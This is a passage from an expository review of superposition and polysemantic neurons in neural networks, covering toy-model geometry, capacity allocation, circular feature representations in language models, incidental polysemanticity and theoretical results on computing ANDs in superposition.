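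A second example had six features in three dimensions. The features formed two sets of three, and those in each set were always active together. The loss fell in distinct stages, each matching a simple movement of the six points that represented the features. The model first found the solution a linear model would find and later moved to an octahedron, with features from different sets at opposite corners. Other runs reached the octahedron by different routes. Elhage and colleagues present these runs as striking cases and did not study how common such jumps are.

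### Dividing a fixed amount of room

All features in the 400-feature experiment were equally important. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied how a network should divide its dimensions when some features matter more than others. They called the dimensionality Dᵢ a feature's capacity and proved that the capacities of all features add up to at most m.

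If a little more room for one feature would lower the loss more than the same amount for another, shifting room to the first improves the network. All features that share dimensions must therefore have the same gain from a little more room when the division is optimal. A feature that already has a full dimension may have a larger gain, but it cannot receive more room, and a dropped feature's gain is too small to justify giving it any. This rule holds for any network in which extra room never raises the loss and the weights can produce every division of the total room.

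To calculate the division exactly, Scherlis and colleagues chose a task that involves computation instead of reconstruction. The features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has to output the single number

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ².

The coefficient vᵢ plays the part of importance. The network has only m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and its output is the total of these squares plus a bias. With the best bias, the expected loss is

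(κ − 1) Σᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Here κ is the kurtosis of a feature, which is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is large for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from zero. The first sum is the loss from giving features the wrong coefficients. The second is the loss from products such as x₁x₂, which appear when a neuron squares a sum of two features but are absent from the correct answer. A high κ makes the loss from dropping a feature large compared with the loss from this interference.

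The smallest case has two features with coefficient 1 and a single neuron. Dropping one feature gives a loss of κ − 1. If the features share the neuron equally, the output is s(x₁ + x₂)² plus a bias, and the loss is 2(κ − 1)(s − 1)² + 4s². The best value of s is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which gives a loss of 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing therefore gives a lower loss when 4/(κ + 1) is less than 1, that is, when κ is above 3, its value for a normal distribution.

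Take a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, has a value anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal likelihood. The average of x² is p/3 and the average of x⁴ is p/5, so

κ = (p/5) / (p/3)² = 9/(5p).

This exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. The table gives losses after rescaling the features to variance 1, so the relevant comparison is within each row.

| p | κ | Loss if the network drops one feature | Loss if both share the neuron |
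|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 17 | 3.58 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 179 | 3.96 |

The same threshold applies to any number of features because it marks a change in the returns to extra room. Once each vector has its best length, a little more room for feature i lowers the loss at the rate

2 [ (κ − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Dᵢ) ]².

If κ is above 3, this gain shrinks as Dᵢ grows, so the network benefits from spreading its dimensions over several features. If κ is below 3, the gain grows, and the network does best by giving whole dimensions to the m features with the largest coefficients and dropping the rest. If κ is exactly 3 and the coefficients are equal, every way of dividing up all m dimensions is equally good.

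Features with different coefficients can share dimensions if their coefficients are close enough. A feature gets its own dimension if its coefficient is above a cutoff that depends on the size of the network. The network drops the feature if its coefficient is below that cutoff divided by (κ − 1)/2. Features between these two limits share dimensions. For p = 0.1, (κ − 1)/2 is 8.5, so features can share even when their coefficients differ by a factor of up to 8.5.

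Scherlis and colleagues trained small networks of this kind with other activation functions and found the same general pattern. Features change abruptly from dropped to fully stored when they are fairly dense, and gradually when they are sparse. The threshold of 3 is less general, and Shi and colleagues point out that applying it to another model requires checking that model's loss and the distribution of its features. The features of the ReLU output model, for instance, are never negative, so their mean is not 0.

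Features also share dimensions differently in the two models. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in the ReLU output model often keeps a dimensionality near 1/2 even as its importance varies widely, because it shares one dimension with a feature pointing the opposite way. In the quadratic model, dimensionality changes smoothly from 0 to 1, and all the features that share dimensions form one large group. Small groups can make a layer easier to read, because one can rotate the axes so that each mixes only a few features, whereas a large group mixes many features on every axis.

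### When the features use all the room

Using up the whole budget restricts a network's geometry, whether the network forms small groups or a large one. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe this restriction with the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ, the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features. F stretches space along perpendicular directions, by factors called eigenvalues. The directions with the same eigenvalue form an eigenspace.

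Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on the perpendicular axis. All five vectors have length 1. F has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis. Dividing each squared length by the eigenvalue gives 1/(3/2) = 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature in the pair, the same dimensionalities as before.

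Ivanov and colleagues proved that this works whenever the dimensionalities add up to exactly m. The proof starts from the inequality

Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ,

which becomes an equality only if wᵢ lies entirely in one eigenspace. The right-hand sides always add up to m. If the left-hand sides do too, every inequality must be an equality, and each feature lies in a single eigenspace. Features with different eigenvalues are then perpendicular and do not interfere. Within each eigenspace, the features form a tight frame, which means that together they cover all directions evenly. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved an equivalent result in 2022, when they showed that weights that use up the budget always split into perpendicular groups of this kind.

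Ivanov and colleagues later tested the assumption by training 3,200 versions of the ReLU output model with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and values of p from 1 down to 0.01. In all of them, the dimensionalities added up to approximately m. When features were very sparse, the fit was slightly looser and a few features spread over many eigenspaces.

Using all the available dimensions does not determine how features are arranged, however. Thirty opposite pairs of unit vectors in 30 dimensions give F an eigenvalue of 2 in every direction. Two sets of 30 perpendicular unit vectors, one rotated relative to the other, do the same without any opposite pairs. Every feature has a dimensionality of 1/2 in both arrangements, and each is one large eigenspace under the theorem. Ivanov and colleagues can distinguish such arrangements by also examining the pattern of overlaps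 in WᵀW, but this identifies an arrangement after training and does not explain why training produced it. Their evidence that networks use all the available dimensions also comes only from toy models.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that learned weights in several experiments resemble equiangular tight frames, in which all overlaps have the same size and that size is as small as the Welch bound allows. In one of these experiments, the resemblance held only for the more frequent features.

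### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent, so the chance of one being active didn't depend on which others were active. Real features are often related. For example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same picture. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with sets of features that were always active together, though with unrelated strengths. In other sets, at most one feature could be active at a time.

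With enough room, the model stored features that occurred together at right angles, so that they did not interfere. In a larger model with two sets of such features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the model as a whole was in superposition. With less room, the model placed related features side by side. The resulting positive overlap does less harm than usual because each feature raises the output of another that is probably active anyway. With still less room, the model merged two features a and b into their shared component, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

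In one experiment, a model stored three pairs of related features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, the two members of each pair gradually moved closer together until they merged. The model then stored only principal components, as a linear model does.

Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU output model on the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in passages of Wikipedia text. In their networks, interference from "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". The simplest case of helpful interference is two features that always have the same value x and share one dimension. If both vectors are 1/√2, each output is x/2 + x/2 = x, where the second x/2 is interference from the other feature. The squared lengths of the two vectors add up to 1, whereas storing the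 features separately would require a total of 2.

This calculation extends to larger groups. If the data vary along only m directions, a linear model with m dimensions can reconstruct all n features exactly, with squared lengths that add up to m. Keeping n features apart with a ReLU requires a total squared length of about n. Small layers and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore both favour overlap between related features. In the word model, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

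Both ways of handling interference can operate in one network. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly separate dimensions. The model reconstructed them poorly alone but fairly well in context, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU kept those words from producing "Beatles" where it was absent. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words moderately well, while recovering another 4,073 that well required the ReLU.

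### How months form a circle

The word model also arranged the twelve months in a circle. January appears more often with December and February than with August, so neighbouring months have similar directions. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was perpendicular to the rest.

A smaller experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows how much this shape depends on the number of dimensions, m. They made up twelve features with the same circular pattern of correlations and varied m. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model placed the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, which require at least six dimensions for twelve features. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension. A linear model trained on the same data kept the circular structure where the ReLU model used pairs. Different groups of words also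 lose their shape at different model sizes. As the word model grew, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles mathematically for word embeddings. Suppose that how often two months appear together, relative to their overall frequencies, depends only on the number of months between them. A table of these values then has the same row repeated twelve times, each time shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Word embeddings learn the strongest eigenvectors, and the strongest waves here go through one cycle per year. Month t therefore has the main coordinates

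cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12),

which trace a circle. Weaker waves with two or more cycles per year add ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, similar mathematics gives an open curve with ripples. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model.

The circle survived in embeddings of moderate size even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the season, which still carry information about the order of the months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. For example, it derives the circle of fifths, a standard ordering of musical keys, from the symmetries of major and minor chords.

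### Curved representations in language models

A circle of months could be twelve overlapping features or one two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test to distinguish such cases. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. By this test, three mutually exclusive features at the corners of a triangle are still separate features, even though they span a plane.

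Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. They found circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the complete activation for the other day. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was also closer to Sunday on the circle, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. But GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. Engels and colleagues found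 few other such features and could not tell whether they are rare or hard to detect.

Circles can also arise without any correlation in the data. Small networks that learn addition on a clock face represent numbers by their sines and cosines because these are useful for the calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The cities were uncorrelated in the data, but a linear readout recovered their coordinates with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers averaged out more than 90% of the dimensions and kept only the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. The shape of a representation is therefore not enough to determine whether it comes from words that occur together or from the demands of a task.

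Toy models reproduce the clusters and circles that researchers have found in language models when the training data contain the right correlations. There is less evidence that small regular polytopes occur in language models. Prieto and colleagues note that observations of language models have instead found ordered circles and groups of related features. In toy models, polytopes such as pairs, pentagons and antiprisms appeared with independent, equally important features and a ReLU readout. The quadratic loss produced one large group, and correlated features formed circles when space was limited.

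*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate shape in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To decide where to break lines in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a single direction, even though a linear readout predicts it with an R² of 0.985. Replacing the activation's position within the six dimensions changed the model's decision to break the line.

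According to Gurnee and colleagues, the curve keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinguishable. A single direction would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too many dimensions. The curve does cause some interference. The vectors for counts a moderate distance apart have negative overlaps, and those for counts still further apart have positive ones again.

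A simulation based on a version of the sphere-packing problem reproduced this pattern. It placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same alternating overlaps. The simulation joined the ends of the sequence into a loop to avoid special behaviour there, whereas a character count has a first and a last value.

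## Why some neurons respond to several features

The ReLU output model applies no activation function to its compressed vector, so it cannot show how features line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They found that neurons respond to several features when the features are sparse and outnumber the neurons. A later experiment produced polysemantic neurons even in layers that had at least one neuron for every feature. Adding neurons does much less to fix this accidental mixing than to fix mixing caused by too few neurons.

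### A ReLU on the hidden layer

The new model is

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The inner ReLU ties features to neurons, because rotating all the feature directions together now changes the outputs. A feature with value 1 and weights (1, 0) produces the activations (1, 0) and a reading of 1. With weights (0.71, −0.71), the ReLU sets the second activation to zero and the reading falls to 0.5. Two features with opposite weights can't share a single neuron, because the neuron's activation is zero when only the feature with the negative weight is active.

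Non-negative weights avoid this loss, but two features with such weights are perpendicular only if they share no neurons. Storing m features in m neurons without interference then requires giving each feature its own neuron.

Elhage and colleagues trained this model on 10 features with 5 neurons and set feature importance to Iᵢ = 0.75ⁱ, so the last feature had about 8% of the importance of the first. Models this small were hard to train well, so for each value of p they trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss.

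| Activation probability p | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, for three features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, for five features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, for six features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5, for eight features | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5, for ten features | 10 |

The shared neurons form codes in which each feature activates a different combination of neurons. When p is between 0.2 and 0.5, three features have weights (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1) on two neurons. If the first feature is active alone, ReLU zeroes the negative input to the second neuron, so only the first neuron responds. The second feature activates only the second neuron, and the third activates both. When p is between 0.05 and 0.08, one neuron separates important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature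 also uses three of the other four neurons, and each unimportant feature uses one of them. When p is 0.04 or less, every feature corresponds to one of the ten possible pairs of the five neurons.

Such codes work best when one feature is active at a time. For example, features with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) cancel if both are active at equal strength. With ten features, two or more are active in 99% of inputs at p = 0.5 but in only 6% at p = 0.04, which explains why the model shares more neurons between features as p falls. At intermediate values of p, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons coexist, and the most important features have their own neurons. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this structure would carry over to real models.

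"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes the model as having a significant weakness. Reconstructing an input requires no nonlinear step in the hidden layer, so the inner ReLU only hinders reconstruction, and training finds weights that avoid its effect whenever possible. If the hidden layer has a bias, for example, the bias becomes positive. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) never reaches the flat part of the ReLU, since x₁ − x₂ is at least −1. The output biases can cancel the extra 1, so the neuron can again represent two features in opposite directions. Removing the hidden bias does not fully solve the problem, because a model with enough features can imitate a bias by averaging over many of them. This was one reason to use only five neurons.

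The codes in the table therefore show what happens when a ReLU restricts storage. The results may differ when a network needs the ReLU to compute something. The shift towards polysemantic neurons is more general, since it also appeared in a network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU.

### Two features on one neuron by chance

A network with five neurons cannot give each of ten features its own neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in detail.

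The network is again an autoencoder, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), but it has no biases and at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n). Each training input has a single active feature with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. When only feature i is active, those activations are simply its weights wᵢ, so the loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ],

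where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights. The hidden layer has no activation function, and the L1 penalty is what gives its axes a special meaning. For a feature direction of length 1, the sum is 1 if the direction lies along an axis, 1.41 if two neurons share it equally and 10 if a hundred do.

Apart from the penalty, the loss is zero if every wᵢ has length 1 and no two have a positive inner product. Giving each feature its own neuron satisfies both conditions. Storing two features as an opposite pair on one neuron, with weights of 1 and −1, also satisfies them. The penalty is the same for both arrangements, so the loss does not favour separate neurons, and the outcome depends on the starting weights.

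These are random, with a typical size of about 1/√m, and every feature begins spread over all the neurons. Early in training there is little interference. Leaving out a constant factor, the size of feature i's weight on neuron k then changes at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − λ.

The first term comes from the reconstruction error and is proportional to the size of the weight. The second comes from the penalty and is the same for every weight. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As weights disappear, ‖wᵢ‖² moves closer to 1 and this threshold rises, from roughly 0.1 when a hundred weights of similar size remain to roughly 0.5 when four remain. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

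Two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, may both have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere as the weights grow. The interference pushes both weights down until at least one reaches zero, and that feature must be represented by another neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the interference, so both keep growing in magnitude and the neuron ends up with a large positive weight for dogs and a large negative weight for aeroplanes.

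Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise in the neurons as a possible cause. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training with random noise in effect adds three terms to the loss. These terms lead to neurons that fire rarely and specialise in features with high variance, so noise can have the effect of an explicit penalty. However, this requires either the noise or the layer to distinguish the neuron axes from other directions. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution in every direction, so in a layer without an activation function it does not push features to align with single neurons.

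### How many collisions to expect

The chance that two given features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron is 1/m. They also have opposite signs half the time. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m).

For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. *Incidental polysemanticity* tested 256 features across this range of widths, and the counts followed the formula fairly closely, including the factor of ¼. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000 features.

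These collisions are harmless because no training input contains two features. A commenter on the report predicted that mixing would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features occurred together often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction.

An L1 penalty can keep two features on the neuron they already share, even if they sometimes occur together. When both have value 1, their weights of 1 and −1 cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, a squared error of 2. Giving one feature a small extra weight ε on an unused neuron lowers this error by about 2ε² but raises the penalty by λε. For small enough ε, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so small training steps would not separate the pair. Features that occur together might still avoid forming such pairs earlier in training, when their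 weights are spread over many neurons.

A more serious limitation is that the hidden layer has no activation function. The output of a ReLU neuron is never negative, so it could not represent dogs as +1 and aeroplanes as −1. The researchers suggest that two features could also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and the rest of the network can use the context to tell them apart. They also acknowledge that L1 penalties are uncommon and are not the main reason axes matter in modern networks. The experiments show that accidental mixing is possible, but the formula for the number of collisions may not apply to layers with ReLU neurons.

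### What extra neurons and penalties can do

If polysemantic neurons come only from a shortage of neurons, one neuron per feature is enough to avoid them. Accidental collisions, however, become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that with at least n² neurons for n features, with high probability, every feature starts out with a different neuron that focuses on it alone. The proof shows that this many neurons is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

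Since features collide by chance, changing the course of training may be more efficient than adding that many neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps. Ideally, each copy would then keep one of the features.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a related method. They trained a network with eight neurons to report whether at least one of eight conditions held, each requiring four particular inputs to be on. They then split each neuron into two, divided its input weights between the copies and continued training, without increasing the total number of nonzero weights. Accuracy was 78.7% without the split, 88.7% when they divided the weights at random, and 99.4% when they kept the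 four inputs of each condition together. Keeping those inputs together, however, requires knowing the true features.

Kong and colleagues attribute the original network's low accuracy to superposition, because it had too few neurons for the features. But a single neuron can detect one condition with four positive weights and a negative bias, so eight neurons should in principle be enough for eight conditions. In the original network, only four conditions had a clear pattern of weights. The low accuracy may therefore be due as much to how training went as to a shortage of neurons.

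The effect of an L1 penalty on polysemanticity depends on the network. Jermyn and colleagues found that a penalty that was too weak left more polysemantic solutions, whereas in the model of accidental collisions the penalty helps to create polysemantic neurons. These results are compatible because the penalty depends only on total activation. It discourages a network from spreading one feature over many neurons, but it doesn't stop two features from sharing a neuron.

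If two features often occur together, merging them can lower the penalty. If two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, separate units for them have activations that add up to 2. A single unit along their combined direction can represent both features with an activation of 1.41. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) presents a theory of such mixing in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. According to the theory, mixing comes from the need to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few directions. The mixing depends on how often features are active together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each active 90% of the time occur together in 81% of inputs.

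### Telling the causes apart in a trained network

A list of the things that activate a neuron does not explain why they share it. Shi and colleagues point out that such a list does not show the feature directions or how many features a decoder can recover. Even in a layer known to be in superposition, a neuron might have become polysemantic by accident.

Two further tests, based on the toy models, could help distinguish mixing caused by a shortage of neurons from accidental mixing. The first is to train the same network at several widths m. Mixing from a shortage should stop once every feature can have its own neuron, whereas accidental mixing should decline only in proportion to 1/m. The second is to repeat the training from different random weights. Accidental pairs should change from run to run and be predictable from the starting weights. When neurons are scarce, importance should help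 predict which features share, since the less important features shared neurons in the model with a ReLU on its hidden layer. This second test would be less clear for equally important features, because chance may also decide which of them share during a shortage.

A more direct test would be to move one of a neuron's features to an unused neuron and continue training. If the loss ends no lower than before, sharing the original neuron did not increase the loss. If it ends lower, the original training missed a better arrangement that the same network could have used. A network with no unused neurons would need a different comparison, and all these tests are much harder without a reliable list of the features.

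*Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the final weights alone could reveal why a neuron is polysemantic, or whether a record of the training would also be needed. Lecomte and colleagues later called for measuring the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity, which would help show how much polysemanticity is avoidable. Nobody appears to have measured what share of the polysemantic neurons in a large network results from a shortage of neurons and what share from accidents of training.

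A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may just detect the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied 407 words with several meanings in nine language models. In every model, neuron activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Correcting for this effect in GPT-2 reclassified 6.5% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic in one layer, and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider this a conservative lower bound.

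About 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word. However, the test used words chosen for having several meanings, so this figure does not apply to text in general. One of the examples also fits the explanation poorly. A feature from a sparse autoencoder responds to 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on nearly half of all inputs, so it can hardly be a detector for any particular word.

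## Computing with shared neurons

Most of the networks described so far only have to reproduce their inputs, so they show that a network can store features in superposition and read them back. A useful network also has to compute new information from its features, such as whether two of them are present together. Researchers have studied whether shared neurons can do this, first in a trained network and then in networks with weights designed by hand. Researchers later disputed whether a network was really computing 100 functions with 50 neurons, and the central question was how much one can learn from a network's loss.

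### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of every feature. Active features take values between −1 and 1, and the network has separate weights for reading the features and for writing the outputs:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Computing the absolute value of a single feature takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron responds to positive values, the other to negative values, and the output adds their activations. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this circuit. The calculation needs the hidden ReLU, so training cannot produce a network that bypasses it, as can happen when the network only has to reproduce its input.

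The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features two neurons each. Feature importance was Iᵢ = 0.8ⁱ. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, features shared neurons and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. It did this even though the 20 most important features account for about 99% of the total importance, so the others could lower the loss only a little.

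At intermediate values of p, the network had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as the five-neuron network did. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that many neurons in language models look similar, with a clear meaning only at their highest activations.

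"Toy Models of Superposition" explains how two features could use the same neuron in one network with only a little sharing. Suppose first that the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and adds the result to both outputs. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first output is correct, but the second is 1 instead of 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the first output is 1 instead of 0.

The trained network used unequal weights instead, such as 2 and −½ for reading the features and ½ and 2 for writing the outputs. The neuron then computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂). When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, its activation is ½, which gives the correct value of 1 on the second output and an error of only ¼ on the first. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, its activation is 2, so the first output is correct but the second receives 4. Another neuron, active when x₁ is positive, subtracts more than 4 from the second output, and the output ReLU turns the negative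 total into zero. The remaining error is ¼, and its square is a sixteenth of the original squared error. The second feature can disappear when both features are active, but this seldom happens when they are sparse.

Comparing the losses of these networks at different values of p does not measure the benefit of sharing because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, changing p also changes the task. The experiment also gives each feature its own coordinate in the input and output, so neither is in superposition. In a deep network, a layer may have to take in features that already overlap and produce outputs that overlap too.

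### The AND of every pair

Suppose each of n features is either on or off, with at most s on at once. A layer has to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are on. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that needs far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron's activation is the number of its features that are on, minus one, so it stays at zero unless at least two of them are on. To check whether two particular features are both on, one averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

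If three features are active and each neuron has a 5% chance of being connected to any given feature, the average readings for a pair are as follows.

| State of the pair | Other features that are on | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1.05 |
| One on | 2 | 0.10 |
| Neither on | 3 | 0.007 |

The errors come from neurons that are also connected to other active features. If only one member of the pair is on, one other active feature is enough to activate the neuron. If neither is on, it takes two, which is much less likely. Averaging over many neurons keeps the readings close to these values. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, or one neuron for every 50 pairs, about 25 neurons are connected to both members of a typical pair. Some pairs will have fewer neurons and less reliable readings, so guaranteeing reliable readings for every pair requires a wider layer.

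Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed s, the readings for all pairs can be within ε of the correct answers if the number of neurons grows in proportion to log⁸n/ε². This is slower growth than any power of n, but for a million features, Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸n alone is about 25 billion, using logarithms to base 2. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion, which is only twenty times as many, and dividing log⁸n by ε² removes that advantage when ε is 0.1. The theorem describes how the requirement grows but is of little use for estimating the size of a real layer.

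The design also works when the features are already in superposition. The layer first reads each feature along its own direction, a step that can be merged into the layer's input weights. Interference between the features makes the readings less accurate, so the number of neurons now has to grow roughly as √n. Errors build up over successive layers, so Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with a correction layer that pushes the readings back towards 0 and 1. They conclude that a network with about n^(2/3)s² neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, can imitate a deep logical circuit with n gates per layer. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for deep circuits as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

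Hänni and colleagues also found that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a layer with random weights and no biases, if the layer is wide enough. Two features tend to produce a larger activation together when their weights on a neuron have the same sign than when the weights have opposite signs and partly cancel. Adding the activations of the neurons where the signs agree and subtracting those where they differ therefore recovers the AND. Since this works in a network that was never trained to use these ANDs, being able to read a feature from a trained network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it.

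None of this proves that training would find the sparse design. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the all-pairs task and found dense circuits instead.

### Computing any list of ANDs

The all-pairs layer uses fewer neurons than outputs. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower limit on the number of neurons needed for a different task, which is to compute an ordered list of q ANDs, each for a chosen pair of features. A single network design must be able to compute any such list through changes to its parameters (weights and biases) alone.

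The proof works by counting the possible lists. Two different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must hold enough bits to specify which list the network computes. For 100 features and 100 ANDs, the first output can be any of 4,950 pairs, the second any of the remaining 4,949, and so on. Specifying one of these lists takes about 1,226 bits, and in general the number of bits grows at least in proportion to q log q. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight therefore needs at least about √(q log q) neurons per layer. Adler and Shavit proved a similar limit for networks that make mistakes on some inputs, because many of the lists differ on a large share of inputs and so still need different parameters.

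A layer of m neurons can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features in this sense, far fewer than the exponential number it may be able to store.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It needs about √q · log q neurons per layer and makes no errors if at most two features are on. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, so several copies can run in sequence. In the design of Hänni and colleagues, each input has a random set of neurons, and the AND of two inputs appears where their sets overlap. Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own random set and connect both its inputs to that set. This works well for inputs that appear in only a few ANDs. An input that appears in many would activate too many sets, so Adler and Shavit handle those inputs separately, assigning sets to the inputs instead of the outputs. According to Shi and colleagues,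 Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later identified output sets in the weights of small networks trained on pairwise ANDs.

The all-pairs layer does not break the lower limit, even though it computes q = n(n − 1)/2 outputs with roughly √n neurons, which is roughly the fourth root of q and well below √(q log q). The layer computes a single fixed function covering all pairs, so its weights do not have to record which pairs matter. The readout selects the answer for a particular pair, and the layer's width does not include the readout's weights. In Adler and Shavit's task, the network's own parameters must contain the list of pairs to compute. Their limit applies to a design that can compute any such list, and a network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons.

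Shi and colleagues add that the difference does not come from requiring exact answers. A threshold at ½ turns approximate readings into exact ones, provided every error is smaller than ½.

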